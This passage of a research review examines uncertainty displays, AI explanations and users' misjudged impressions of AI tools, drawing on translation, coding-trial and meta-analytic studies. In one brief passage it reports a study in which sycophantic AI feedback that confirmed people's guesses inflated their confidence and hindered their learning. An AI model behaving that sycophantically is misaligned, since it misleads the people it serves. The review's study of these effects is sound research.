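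The effect of showing the marks differed between the languages. Italian translators with highlights edited marked text about twice as often as their unaided colleagues, and their editing of unmarked text increased by an even larger factor. They seem to have become more willing to edit text whether or not it was marked. Dutch translators with highlights edited marked text about as often as their unaided colleagues, but unmarked text only about half to two-thirds as often. That would be efficient if the unmarked text was fine, but harmful if they had stopped reading it carefully, as may also have happened to the people who searched dictated text for errors in Vertanen and Kristensson's study.

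Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture affects how people respond to highlights, because the contrast between the two languages was consistent across translators. But both comparisons depend on the three translators per language who worked with plain text. The Italian ones edited 5% of all characters and the Dutch ones 14%. If the three Italians happened to be light editors and the three Dutch translators heavy ones, the same pattern would appear without any cultural difference.

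The projection method is valuable, and researchers could apply it to any display as long as some participants work without that display. The method would be more convincing with more of those participants, or if each translator worked both with and without highlights.

In the projection, only 55% of the unaided Italian translators' edits and 40% of the unaided Dutch translators' edits fell within the oracle highlights, even though the highlights were based on agreement among other professionals. Experts disagree about what needs changing in a translation, so no display can mark exactly the words the next translator will want to change.

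#### The questionnaire

In a questionnaire after the main stage, the translators generally found the highlights reasonably accurate but did not think they improved speed or quality. Most said that the highlights had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Even among the six translators with oracle highlights, only one commented that they made the work faster and easier.

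Several translators called the marks a distraction because many marked passages contained no mistakes. Some had noticed errors that the display missed, so they decided to ignore it and check every sentence. That was reasonable, because a signal that catches two-thirds of the serious errors is of little use to a translator who is responsible for the whole text and reads every sentence anyway.

Other translation tools have received better ratings. In *TRANSLATIONCORRECT*, Wasti, Hung and colleagues (2025) compared annotating errors in a spreadsheet with annotating them in their own editor, which can highlight and explain likely errors. The 12 participants, all native speakers of the target languages, each annotated two sentences per condition. They reported significantly less mental demand and frustration when using the editor with explained highlights than when using the spreadsheet.

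The paper describes this as greater efficiency, but its evidence is workload ratings, which don't measure speed or the number of errors found. The spreadsheet is also a weak baseline, because the editor was more convenient in many other ways. Average frustration fell from 3.50 with the spreadsheet to 1.83 in the new editor without highlights, and only slightly further, to 1.75, with highlights and explanations. Mental demand, by contrast, was about the same in the spreadsheet and the plain editor (4.10 and 4.17) and fell to 2.67 with the explained highlights.

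### Medicine and fraud review

Many experiments with other professionals test explanations of why an AI reached its output rather than uncertainty displays. Explanations come with both right and wrong outputs, so users have to judge from an explanation's content whether to believe it.

Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, had dermatologists judge images of skin lesions without AI, with an AI's diagnosis, and with a diagnosis plus an explanation in terms that dermatologists use themselves. The AI's diagnoses made the dermatologists more accurate. Adding explanations raised their confidence and their trust in the system, but did not significantly improve accuracy further. The extra confidence made the dermatologists overconfident unless they had been underconfident before, in which case it brought their confidence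 closer to their accuracy. Overconfidence matters here because a dermatologist who doubts a diagnosis can order a biopsy.

Amarasinghe and colleagues tested explanations with professional fraud analysts in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They started from an earlier study of online purchases that had found explanations useful, and changed the parts of its design that differed from the analysts' real work. They found no evidence that any of the explanation methods helped under the more realistic design.

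This result doesn't carry over directly to uncertainty displays, but studies of them also need more than real professionals. The cases, scoring and comparison group have to match the job too.

### What professional samples add and cost

Professionals' working habits largely determine what a display can change. Programmers run their code to see whether it works, and some translators check every sentence, whether or not the display marks it. Both groups ignored marks that did not match their own judgement. An experiment with novices would miss this, and might overstate the effect of a weak signal or understate how well people can use a good one.

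Experiments with professionals can still be unrealistic. The programmers corrected short practice exercises under a time limit, without the years of familiarity they have with their own company's code. The translators used an editor without a spellchecker, glossary or store of past translations. Sarti and colleagues left these out so that translators who knew them better wouldn't have an advantage. But a translator with a good glossary can check a highlighted term in seconds, which might make highlights more useful.

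The main cost of professional samples is their size. Consider the time results in QE4PE, with six translators per condition across the two languages. As in the protocol for testing word highlighting, suppose that translators' average log times have a standard deviation of 0.40 and that practice speed correlates with later speed at 0.7. Adjusting for practice speed reduces the standard deviation to 0.40 × √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.29. The standard error of the difference between two conditions is then:

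0.29 × √(2 ÷ 6) = 0.165

With so few participants, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 3.1 standard errors. Here that is 0.51 in log time, so a display would have to cut working time by about 40%. Within one language, with three translators per condition, it would have to cut the time by more than half. No plausible highlight saves that much, so the absence of a consistent speed gain is very weak evidence against savings of 5% or 10%, which would still matter to a translation company.

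Detecting a 10% saving under the same assumptions would take about 115 translators per condition. A within-subjects design, in which every translator corrected half the documents with highlights and half without, would need only about 70 translators in total if their speeds in the two halves also correlated at 0.7. Carry-over is a risk, but translators who work for a company every day could alternate between conditions for weeks, which would also show whether they learn to use the highlights or to ignore them.

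## When users' impressions and measured results disagree

In the QE4PE study, translators with highlights corrected more of the planted errors, yet most said the highlights hadn't helped. People can also be wrong in the other direction, feeling faster or surer while working more slowly or making more mistakes. Questionnaire answers are still evidence, but researchers need to find out what those answers predict.

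### Usability research before modern AI

*Measuring Usability: Preference vs. Performance* (Nielsen and Levy, 1994) analysed 113 cases from 57 studies of computer systems. Users generally preferred the system they worked with more efficiently, but in a quarter of the cases they did not. Users' preferences are therefore a useful but unreliable way to choose between two designs.

In *Measuring Usability: Are Effectiveness, Efficiency, and Satisfaction Really Correlated?* (Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk, 2000), 87 people searched for information to solve 20 programming problems. The time they took had almost no correlation with the quality of their solutions. The researchers also reviewed three years of papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction and found that 11 of 19 experiments with complex tasks had measured only one or two of the three parts of usability.

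Hornbæk and Law (2007) collected the raw data from 73 studies for their *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*. The last column below is the square of the correlation, which gives the share of variation that two measures have in common.

| Measures | Average correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness and efficiency | 0.25 | 6% |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | 0.20 | 4% |
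| Effectiveness and satisfaction | 0.16 | 3% |

These low figures are compatible with Nielsen and Levy's more favourable result. Within a study, some people give high ratings to everything and some work fast with any system, which weakens the correlation between ratings and performance. Averaging over many people removes much of that variation, so average ratings can identify the better of two systems even if one person's rating is a poor guide to that person's performance.

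Noisy measurement also lowers correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that isn't noise. If a satisfaction questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and the time a person saves over a handful of tasks has a reliability of 0.3, then even a perfect true correlation between them would show up as only √(0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.49. A weak correlation in a short experiment is therefore poor evidence that people can't tell what helps them.

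### Preferences for AI explanations

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested two common shortcuts in research on AI explanations. One is asking people which explanation they prefer or trust. The other is using a proxy task, in which people predict what the AI will decide instead of making the decision themselves.

Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk looked at 24 photographs of meals. For each one, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. Its example explanations showed four photographs of meals it classed as similar, and its ingredient explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds, each for half of the meals.

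In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's decision. In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Example explanations | Ingredient explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
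| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Trusted more by | 58% | 42% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the real decision** | | |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted more by | 35% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The preference reversed between the two tasks. People who made real decisions also preferred the explanations that were worse at helping them catch the AI's errors. That 15-point difference was significant (p = .01), while the 3-point difference in the other direction was not. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results.

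Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. Participants in the proxy experiment had to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding. People making a real decision can simply accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that participants in the second experiment did this to avoid working through the ingredients, and may also have thought an AI more competent if its reasoning was harder to follow. The researchers did not ask those participants about mental effort, so these ideas remain untested.

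Examples may have exposed more errors for a simpler reason. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. That mistake is easy to see when four photographs of fries appear beside the plate of churros.

The experiment is weaker evidence against preference ratings than its frequent use as a warning suggests. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. Based on the figures in the table, it was about 74% with examples and 73% with ingredients when the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was wrong on one meal in ten, accuracy would be higher with ingredient explanations, at 77.7% compared with 76.5%. The two would be equal at an error rate of about 17%. Participants' preference was a poor guide to catching errors, but it might not have been a bad choice for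 a more accurate AI.

People's ratings also matched their performance when those with explanations were compared with those who had only recommendations. People with explanations rated the AI's helpfulness at 3.78 out of 5 and got 74% of the decisions right, while those without rated it at 3.26 and got 68% right. Both differences were significant, although the group without explanations was small.

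Interviews can also distort preferences. The researchers asked 11 people to make the same real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the example explanations, as in the proxy experiment. Having to talk about the explanations may have made participants attend to them more closely. Because the group was small and mostly graduate students, the difference may also be due to chance or to who took part.

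### Developers who felt faster

The best-known gap between felt and measured speed comes from a randomised trial of AI coding tools. The trial tested AI assistance as a whole, not a transparency tool, so it does not show whether uncertainty displays save time. It is relevant here because participants gave numerical estimates that the researchers could compare with measurements.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers through METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether AI could be used for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers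 used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in time with AI | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

Even after the trial, the developers thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time, when their work had actually taken about a fifth longer. The size of the slowdown is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but even the lower end is far from a 20% saving.

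The measured times are self-reports, because developers recorded how long each task took them. They could have noticed the slowdown by adding up their own records. Their forecasts for individual tasks were also reasonable, and had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times. They could tell long tasks from short ones but misjudged how AI affected completion times.

Becker and colleagues found evidence that five factors contributed to the slowdown. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor. Finally, the developers were overoptimistic about the AI. They were free to work without it and might have done so more often if they had known it was slowing them down.

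#### The 2026 follow-up

METR (2026) reported on a second experiment that began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. For the original developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new ones, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

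METR considers these results very weak evidence, because people's enthusiasm for AI affected which developers and tasks entered the experiment. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

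All of this removes the people and tasks for which AI probably saves the most time, so METR believes the true saving is likely larger than the estimates. Time had also become harder to record, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

The follow-up therefore can't show whether developers still overestimate the benefit. If the true saving among the original developers had grown to 18% and they still believed it was 20%, their impression would be about right, but only because the tools had improved.

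METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might reduce refusals to take part, and fixed tasks for everyone, which would prevent developers from holding some back. It is also considering assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would also solve the problem of withheld tasks, but more developers might refuse to take part, and the experiment would need more participants to detect an effect.

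Surveys avoid these difficulties but rely on impressions. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, 349 technical workers in METR's May 2026 survey reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) warns that respondents' answers may be unrealistic, citing the gap of about 40 percentage points in the 2025 trial.

### Confidence in wrong advice

Confidence is another impression that can move in the wrong direction. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, because good advice would have made it reasonable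 to follow the AI.

In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The second experiment used stored answers, so technical failures of the live model can't explain the difference.

Only the third experiment, with 812 people, measured both accuracy and confidence. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

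| | Correct | Declined | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 17% | 29.6 |
| AI, no money at stake | 10% | 1% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 33% | 21% | 37.7 |
| AI, money at stake | 17% | 2% | 73.5 |

If we read the confidence ratings as percentages, people without AI and with no money at stake were overconfident by about 2 points, and those with AI by about 66. The first figure is rough because the average includes ratings for questions people declined, and it's unclear what confidence in "I don't know" means. This hardly affects the second figure, since people with AI declined almost no questions.

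Financial incentives made people a little more careful. On average, they asked the AI for advice on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and they got more answers right. But under the payment rule, the average person with AI would still have lost 38 cents, compared with 8 cents for the average person without it and nothing for someone who declined every question.

The last two experiments reminded people of the payment rule at every question, and the final one displayed the advice automatically. AI advice again lowered accuracy, from 28% to 11% and from 27% to 7% when no money was at stake.

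These results show that people can become more confident and less accurate at the same time, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary AI use. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three newer models, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. They did not test an uncertainty display. Such a warning might have reduced people's confidence, and their set-up would be a demanding test of it.

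### Factuality highlights that people liked

Much of the evidence on uncertainty displays consists of user ratings. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) asked 208 IBM employees to compare ways of marking how well an AI's answer agreed with a source text. Participants saw a question, the answer and the source, and rated the designs, but they did not have to find or correct errors.

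The designs either coloured the whole answer on a scale from red to green, coloured only the doubtful parts, or added numerical scores with coloured underlines. Each came in two versions, one marking phrases and the other single terms.

Participants liked coloured phrases best. In the second experiment, where they ranked all the designs together, they significantly preferred this design to all the others. Its trust rating was 3.31 out of 7 in the first experiment and 3.67 in the second, compared with 2.63 and 2.75 for plain text. In the first experiment, participants also rated it as easier for checking accuracy, at 4.74 compared with 4.29 (p = .03), but the difference was not significant in the second, at 5.03 compared with 4.81 (p = .27).

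The comparison between designs is sound because everyone rated all six, with the same text and in a partly randomised order. It gives designers good reason to avoid putting a number on every term, because people in the second experiment rated that design significantly harder to check than plain text. That experiment used medical and workplace questions with more marks on the page, and one participant said the numbers made the text difficult to read.

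The comparison with plain text is weaker because participants always saw the plain version first. They had already read the answer and the source before they saw any highlights, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity. The highlights were also unusually accurate, since the researchers had created the errors and derived the scores from the correct information.

It is unclear whether more trust was desirable, since about half of the answer in the first experiment was wrong. Do and colleagues argue that the highlights helped people calibrate their trust. People who had first thought the answer accurate came to trust the AI less, and those who had noticed its errors came to trust it more, perhaps because the highlights confirmed what they had seen.

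But the same pattern can arise from regression to the mean, where extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when people rate something again. The group that started with a high opinion had only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second. Researchers could test for regression to the mean by having some people rate the plain text twice and checking whether their ratings also converge.

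A company can therefore use the study to learn which design its users are likely to accept. Testing whether coloured phrases lead them to catch more errors would require an experiment that includes errors for them to find.

### Better decisions without better understanding

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, draw on a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five ways. Participants made better decisions when told how the AI had performed on similar past cases, especially when the AI was confident but wrong, but not when told its overall accuracy. Yet participants did not report understanding the system better.

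Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn how far to rely on an AI by seeing how it performs, not through explanation. Alternatively, understanding may have been the wrong thing to ask about. A person who learns that an AI got only four of ten similar cases right knows to distrust it here, without understanding any better how it works. A question about when to follow the AI would have better matched the information the display provided.

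### Four combinations

The table sorts the main cases by whether people felt a benefit and whether researchers measured one.

| Benefit | Case | Impression | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and measured | Explanations added to recommendations (Buçinca and colleagues) | More helpful | 74% correct, up from 68% |
| Felt only | AI coding tools in early 2025 (Becker and colleagues) | 20% less time | 19% more time |
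| Felt only | Wrong AI advice (Marcoccia and colleagues) | Confidence of 76, up from 30 | 10% correct, down from 28% |
| Measured only | Record on similar past cases (Gurney and colleagues) | No better understanding | Better decisions |
| Measured only, tentatively | Highlighted translations (Sarti and colleagues) | Mostly no help | More planted errors corrected |
| Neither | Probability highlights on code (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | 2.93 out of 7 for usefulness | No faster, no more accurate |

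The cases with highlights fall in the lower half of the table, and both felt-only cases involve an AI that did part of the work or supplied an answer. This may be a coincidence in such a small selection, but it would make sense, because an AI that writes code or answers a question visibly does something for the user, while a highlight gives the user more to check.

This table doesn't show how common each combination is, because researchers are more likely to publish and discuss a surprising mismatch than an agreement. The impressions are also of different things (helpfulness, time saved, confidence and understanding), and a person could be right about one and wrong about another.

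### Possible causes

#### Ease mistaken for speed

People may think work is going faster when it feels easier. Some developers in the 2025 trial said their work took less effort with AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Time spent this way may seem to pass faster than time spent programming.

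The evidence for this is thin, however. Becker and colleagues list trading speed for ease as a factor whose role in the slowdown is unclear. The meal experiments don't support a simple preference for ease either, because people who made real decisions preferred the explanations that participants in the proxy experiment had found more demanding. Researchers could test the idea by asking participants to rate their effort and estimate their time after every task. If ease is the cause, people should most overestimate the time saved on the tasks that felt easiest.

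#### No comparison

A developer who fixes a bug with AI never finds out how long the same bug would have taken without it, so any estimate of the time saved probably comes from expectation. The developers' estimate after the trial, 20%, was close to their forecast of 24%, as if months of experience had barely changed their minds.

Users who try both versions of a tool can still prefer the one they do worse with if they don't see their results. In the meal experiments, people used both kinds of explanation and preferred the one with which they caught fewer errors.

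#### Unnoticed errors

Someone who accepts a wrong answer and never learns it was wrong remembers the question as having gone smoothly. This fits the results for the film questions, where people had no sign that the advice was wrong, and for the ingredient explanations, where people answered incorrectly in more than half of the cases the AI got wrong.

Confidence may also rise merely because people receive advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people's confidence rose after AI advice in most conditions, regardless of how many AIs advised them, but their accuracy depended on the number. When predicting incomes, for example, people were right 73.7% of the time with advice from three AIs and 70.6% with advice from one. In an experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule. Feedback that confirmed their guesses raised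 their confidence by an average of 9.5 points and made them less likely to find the rule, while random examples lowered confidence by 56.8 points.

Unnoticed errors can't explain the developers' mistake about time. All of them said they had to modify the AI's code, and three-quarters said they read every line. They knew the AI made errors and still thought it had saved them time. Impressions of speed and accuracy therefore probably go wrong for different reasons, and correcting one may not help correct the other. Telling people which answers were wrong should correct their confidence, while an on-screen clock would do more to correct their sense of time.

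### Measuring the gap

A usefulness rating of 5 out of 7 can't be checked against measured results, because no measurement uses the same scale. To find out whether users are mistaken, researchers have to ask them for estimates in the same units as the measurements, such as minutes and percent correct.

Suppose two groups each answer 20 questions, one with an uncertainty display and one without. Afterwards, the researchers ask the display group four questions:

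- How many minutes did the 20 questions take you?
- How many minutes would they have taken you without the highlights?
- What percentage of your answers are right?
- What percentage would have been right without the highlights?

The measured figures for the display group come from the log and the answer key, and those for work without the display come from the baseline group.

| | Minutes | Percent correct |
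|---|---|---|
| Estimate with the display | 40 | 90% |
| Estimate without it | 60 | 60% |
| **Perceived benefit** | **20 saved** | **+30 points** |
| Measured with the display | 44 | 80% |
| Measured in the baseline group | 48 | 75% |
| **Measured benefit** | **4 saved** | **+5 points** |
| **Gap** | **16 minutes** | **25 points** |

The gap arose because these participants misjudged both their own performance and how people do without the display. They thought they had finished 4 minutes faster than they did, and they overestimated how long the work takes without the display by 12 minutes, compared with the baseline group's actual time. Most of their error about time saved therefore came from the second estimate. They also overestimated their own accuracy score by 10 points and underestimated the baseline group's by 15.

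The baseline group should estimate its time and score too. If its members also think they finished 4 minutes sooner than they did, the display isn't responsible for that part of the gap.

A forecast before the first task shows what people expect, and an estimate after the last one shows how far experience has changed that expectation. Researchers should collect all estimates before they reveal any scores, and ask for minutes and percentages before general opinions, since someone who has just called a tool excellent may feel obliged to say it saved time. They should also word the question the same way each time. In the developer trial, the forecasts were about single tasks and the later estimate was about the whole study, so some of the difference between 24% and 20% may come from the difference between the questions.

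The gap between estimated and measured time savings needs a confidence interval. Even if we treat the developers' estimate of a 20% saving as exact, the uncertainty in the measured slowdown puts the gap between 22 and 59 percentage points. If a display changes task time by only a few percent, a small experiment could easily produce a large gap by chance.

Researchers may also want to know which people misjudge the benefit. That requires a within-subjects experiment, because a between-subjects experiment can't measure the benefit for each person. Each person also needs to do many tasks. With only a few, most of the apparent differences in how far people misjudge the benefit would be noise.

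### What satisfaction is good for

Satisfaction is one of the three parts of usability in the ISO standard, and it is worth measuring for its own sake. People who use a tool all day benefit if it makes their work less tedious, even if they finish no sooner.

Users' impressions also matter because a tool has no effect on people who don't use it. Buçinca and colleagues accept that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and follow its advice. Suppose one display saves its users 10% of their working time, but only 30% of people leave it switched on. Another saves 5%, and 80% leave it on. Averaged over everyone, the first saves 3% and the second 4%, so a company might reasonably choose the second, even though it saves each user less time.

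In METR's follow-up, some developers preferred working with AI so strongly that they turned down $50 an hour to work on tasks of their own choosing, because they would have had to do half of the work without it. Turning down the money is better evidence of satisfaction than a rating, but it doesn't show whether AI made them faster.

Fatigue is a further reason to take people's reports seriously. If a display makes checking less tiring, people may miss fewer errors, but only late in the day. A 20-minute experiment would find higher satisfaction and no difference in performance, and researchers might wrongly dismiss the ratings. They could test for a delayed benefit by following people over whole working days, asking at intervals how tired they are, and comparing how many errors they miss in the morning and the afternoon.

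Satisfaction can also do harm by keeping a bad tool in use. The developers in the 2025 trial were free to stop using AI on any task, but most kept using it even though it slowed them down. If users liked a display that reassured them without helping them find errors, more of them would leave it on and more errors would get through.

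## What reviews and pooled analyses find

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect the modest effects a display is likely to have. A meta-analysis reduces the influence of chance by pooling the results of many experiments. The four meta-analyses discussed here suggest that AI assistance helps people considerably and that explaining the AI's output adds little. None gives a pooled estimate of the effect of adding an uncertainty display to the same AI output.

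### What pooling adds

The medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues could reliably detect only accuracy differences of about 15 percentage points or more. Pooling ten experiments of that size on the same display would reduce the smallest detectable difference to about 4.7 points (15 ÷ √10).

A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that a display has the same effect in every experiment, which is unlikely when tasks and participants differ. Researchers usually fit a random-effects model instead, which estimates both the average effect and how much the true effect varies. The confidence interval shows how precisely they know the average. A company choosing a display for its own product needs the prediction interval, which is wider and shows where the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall.

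Most meta-analyses convert every result to the same scale, Hedges' g, with a small correction for small samples:

Hedges' g = difference between group averages ÷ standard deviation of people's scores

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.2 means a difference of 2 points.

With enough experiments, researchers can also look for moderators, which are study features, such as the type of task, that correlate with larger or smaller effects. Nobody assigns these features to experiments at random, so a moderator may only reflect some other difference between the studies.

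### AI assistance as a whole

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well people did with the AI, with enough statistical detail to calculate an effect size.

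On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Whether combining people with AI helped depended mainly on which was better at the task. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people alone classified 81% of bird images correctly, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to overrule the AI, but they can't test this with their data.

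Comparing the combination with the better of the two is slightly unfair to the combination, because chance affects which one looks better. Suppose people and the AI are both right 75% of the time, and the experiment measures people's average with a standard error of 2 points. Picking the higher figure each time gives an average benchmark of 75.8%, so a combination that is also right 75% of the time would appear to lose by 0.8 points. This bias is too small to explain the large losses where the AI was clearly better.

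Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search the literature, select 420 papers and extract 1,955 effects. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This loss looks larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap and the two analyses cover almost entirely different studies. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so the comparison with the better of the two rests on a small part of the evidence.

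### Adding a display to the AI

Neither of these comparisons shows whether a display helps. Suppose an experiment gives these results:

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 65% |
| AI alone | 80% |
| People with AI | 76% |
| People with AI and an uncertainty display | 78% |

The display has raised people's accuracy by 2 points, but they still do worse than the AI alone, so the result would count as a loss in a meta-analysis like the ones above. The gain matters to a hospital that must leave the decision to a doctor. If a company is free to automate the task, it should also consider whether it needs a person.

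In the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also split the effects by whether people had seen the AI's confidence or an explanation. The table gives the average g for each group, with its 95% confidence interval.

| What people saw | Effects | Against the better of the two alone | Against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) |
| No AI confidence | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) |
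| Explanation | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |

None of the differences between groups was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that confidence and explanations do not, on average, affect how well people work with AI, and suggest that researchers focus less on both.

That conclusion is too strong for showing the AI's confidence. In the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone, experiments that showed confidence did better by 0.17 standard deviations. If we treat the two groups of experiments as independent, the interval for this difference runs from about −0.11 to 0.45. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a range from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 4.5. In the comparison with people alone, experiments that showed confidence did worse. The two results could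 easily conflict if these experiments also used different tasks and AI systems.

The 2026 update has the same weakness. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI assistance helped people more in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002), which the 2024 analysis had not found. They call their moderator results exploratory, did not correct for the number of comparisons, and warn that the features of the experiments overlap. They report no separate result for confidence displays in the text.

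#### Comparisons within experiments

It is better to pool experiments that each compared the AI with and without the added information, because the task and the AI are then the same in both conditions. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) did this for explanations in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, and found nine suitable articles containing 11 such comparisons. Explanations had an average effect on accuracy of 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30 and a prediction interval from −0.59 to 0.74. If the standard deviation were 10 points, an explanation in a new setting could plausibly lower accuracy by about 6 points or raise it by about 7. The largest gain in the sample came from a group of only 15 people.

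Schemmer and colleagues counted an AI's confidence ratings as explanations, so two of their 11 comparisons tested the effect of showing those ratings. In one, an experiment on dog breeds by Fügener and colleagues, the 152 people who saw the AI's confidence classified 80.1% of the images correctly, compared with 79.9% for the 160 who saw only its answer. People followed the AI less when they saw its confidence, but this did not make them more accurate. In the other experiment, on predicting people's incomes, only nine people saw the confidence rating. They scored 69.8%, compared with 70.0% without the rating.

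The average of these two results is a g of 0.02, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.23. About 95% of the weight comes from the dog-image experiment, so the average adds little to what that experiment shows alone. On this estimate, a gain of more than about 2 points is unlikely for that task and that AI.

A third study, by Bansal and colleagues, used book and beer reviews as well as the law school questions described earlier. People who saw the AI's confidence did about as well as people who also saw explanations. On book reviews, for example, they scored 90.5%, compared with 91% to 92%. Explanations therefore added little to a confidence score. The results don't show how much the score itself helped, because every group that saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence.

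#### The 2026 estimate for explanations

Haag (2026) tripled the number of articles to 27 in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. The comparison of AI with and without explanations covers 7,706 participants and gives an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If the standard deviation is 10 points, explanations add 0.9 points. A single experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to detect this effect reliably, so we should expect individual studies to disagree.

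Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation, exclusions after assignment and selective reporting:

| Risk of bias | Average effect of explanations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Without the studies at high risk of bias, the effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06), which suggests that part of the average gain comes from weak methods. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether explanations listed the factors behind a prediction, showed similar examples or described what would have changed the outcome.

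These figures are a poor guide to the effect of uncertainty displays, because explanations accompany right and wrong answers alike. In some studies in Haag's sample, the AI-only group also saw a confidence score, so the analysis measured what an explanation adds to an uncertainty display. The analysis did not cover decision time, so it can't show whether explanations slow people down.

### What studies measure

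Pooled estimates can only cover what researchers measured. Hullman, Qiao and colleagues (2018), in *In Pursuit of Error*, reviewed 86 publications that tested visual displays of uncertainty, such as weather maps and charts of medical risk. For each measure in a study, they traced an "evaluation path" from the aim of the test to the analysis. The 86 publications contained 372 paths, an average of 4.3 each:

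| Aim | Paths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 241 | 65% |
| How people interpret the display | 64 | 17% |
| User experience, such as preference or satisfaction | 67 | 18% |

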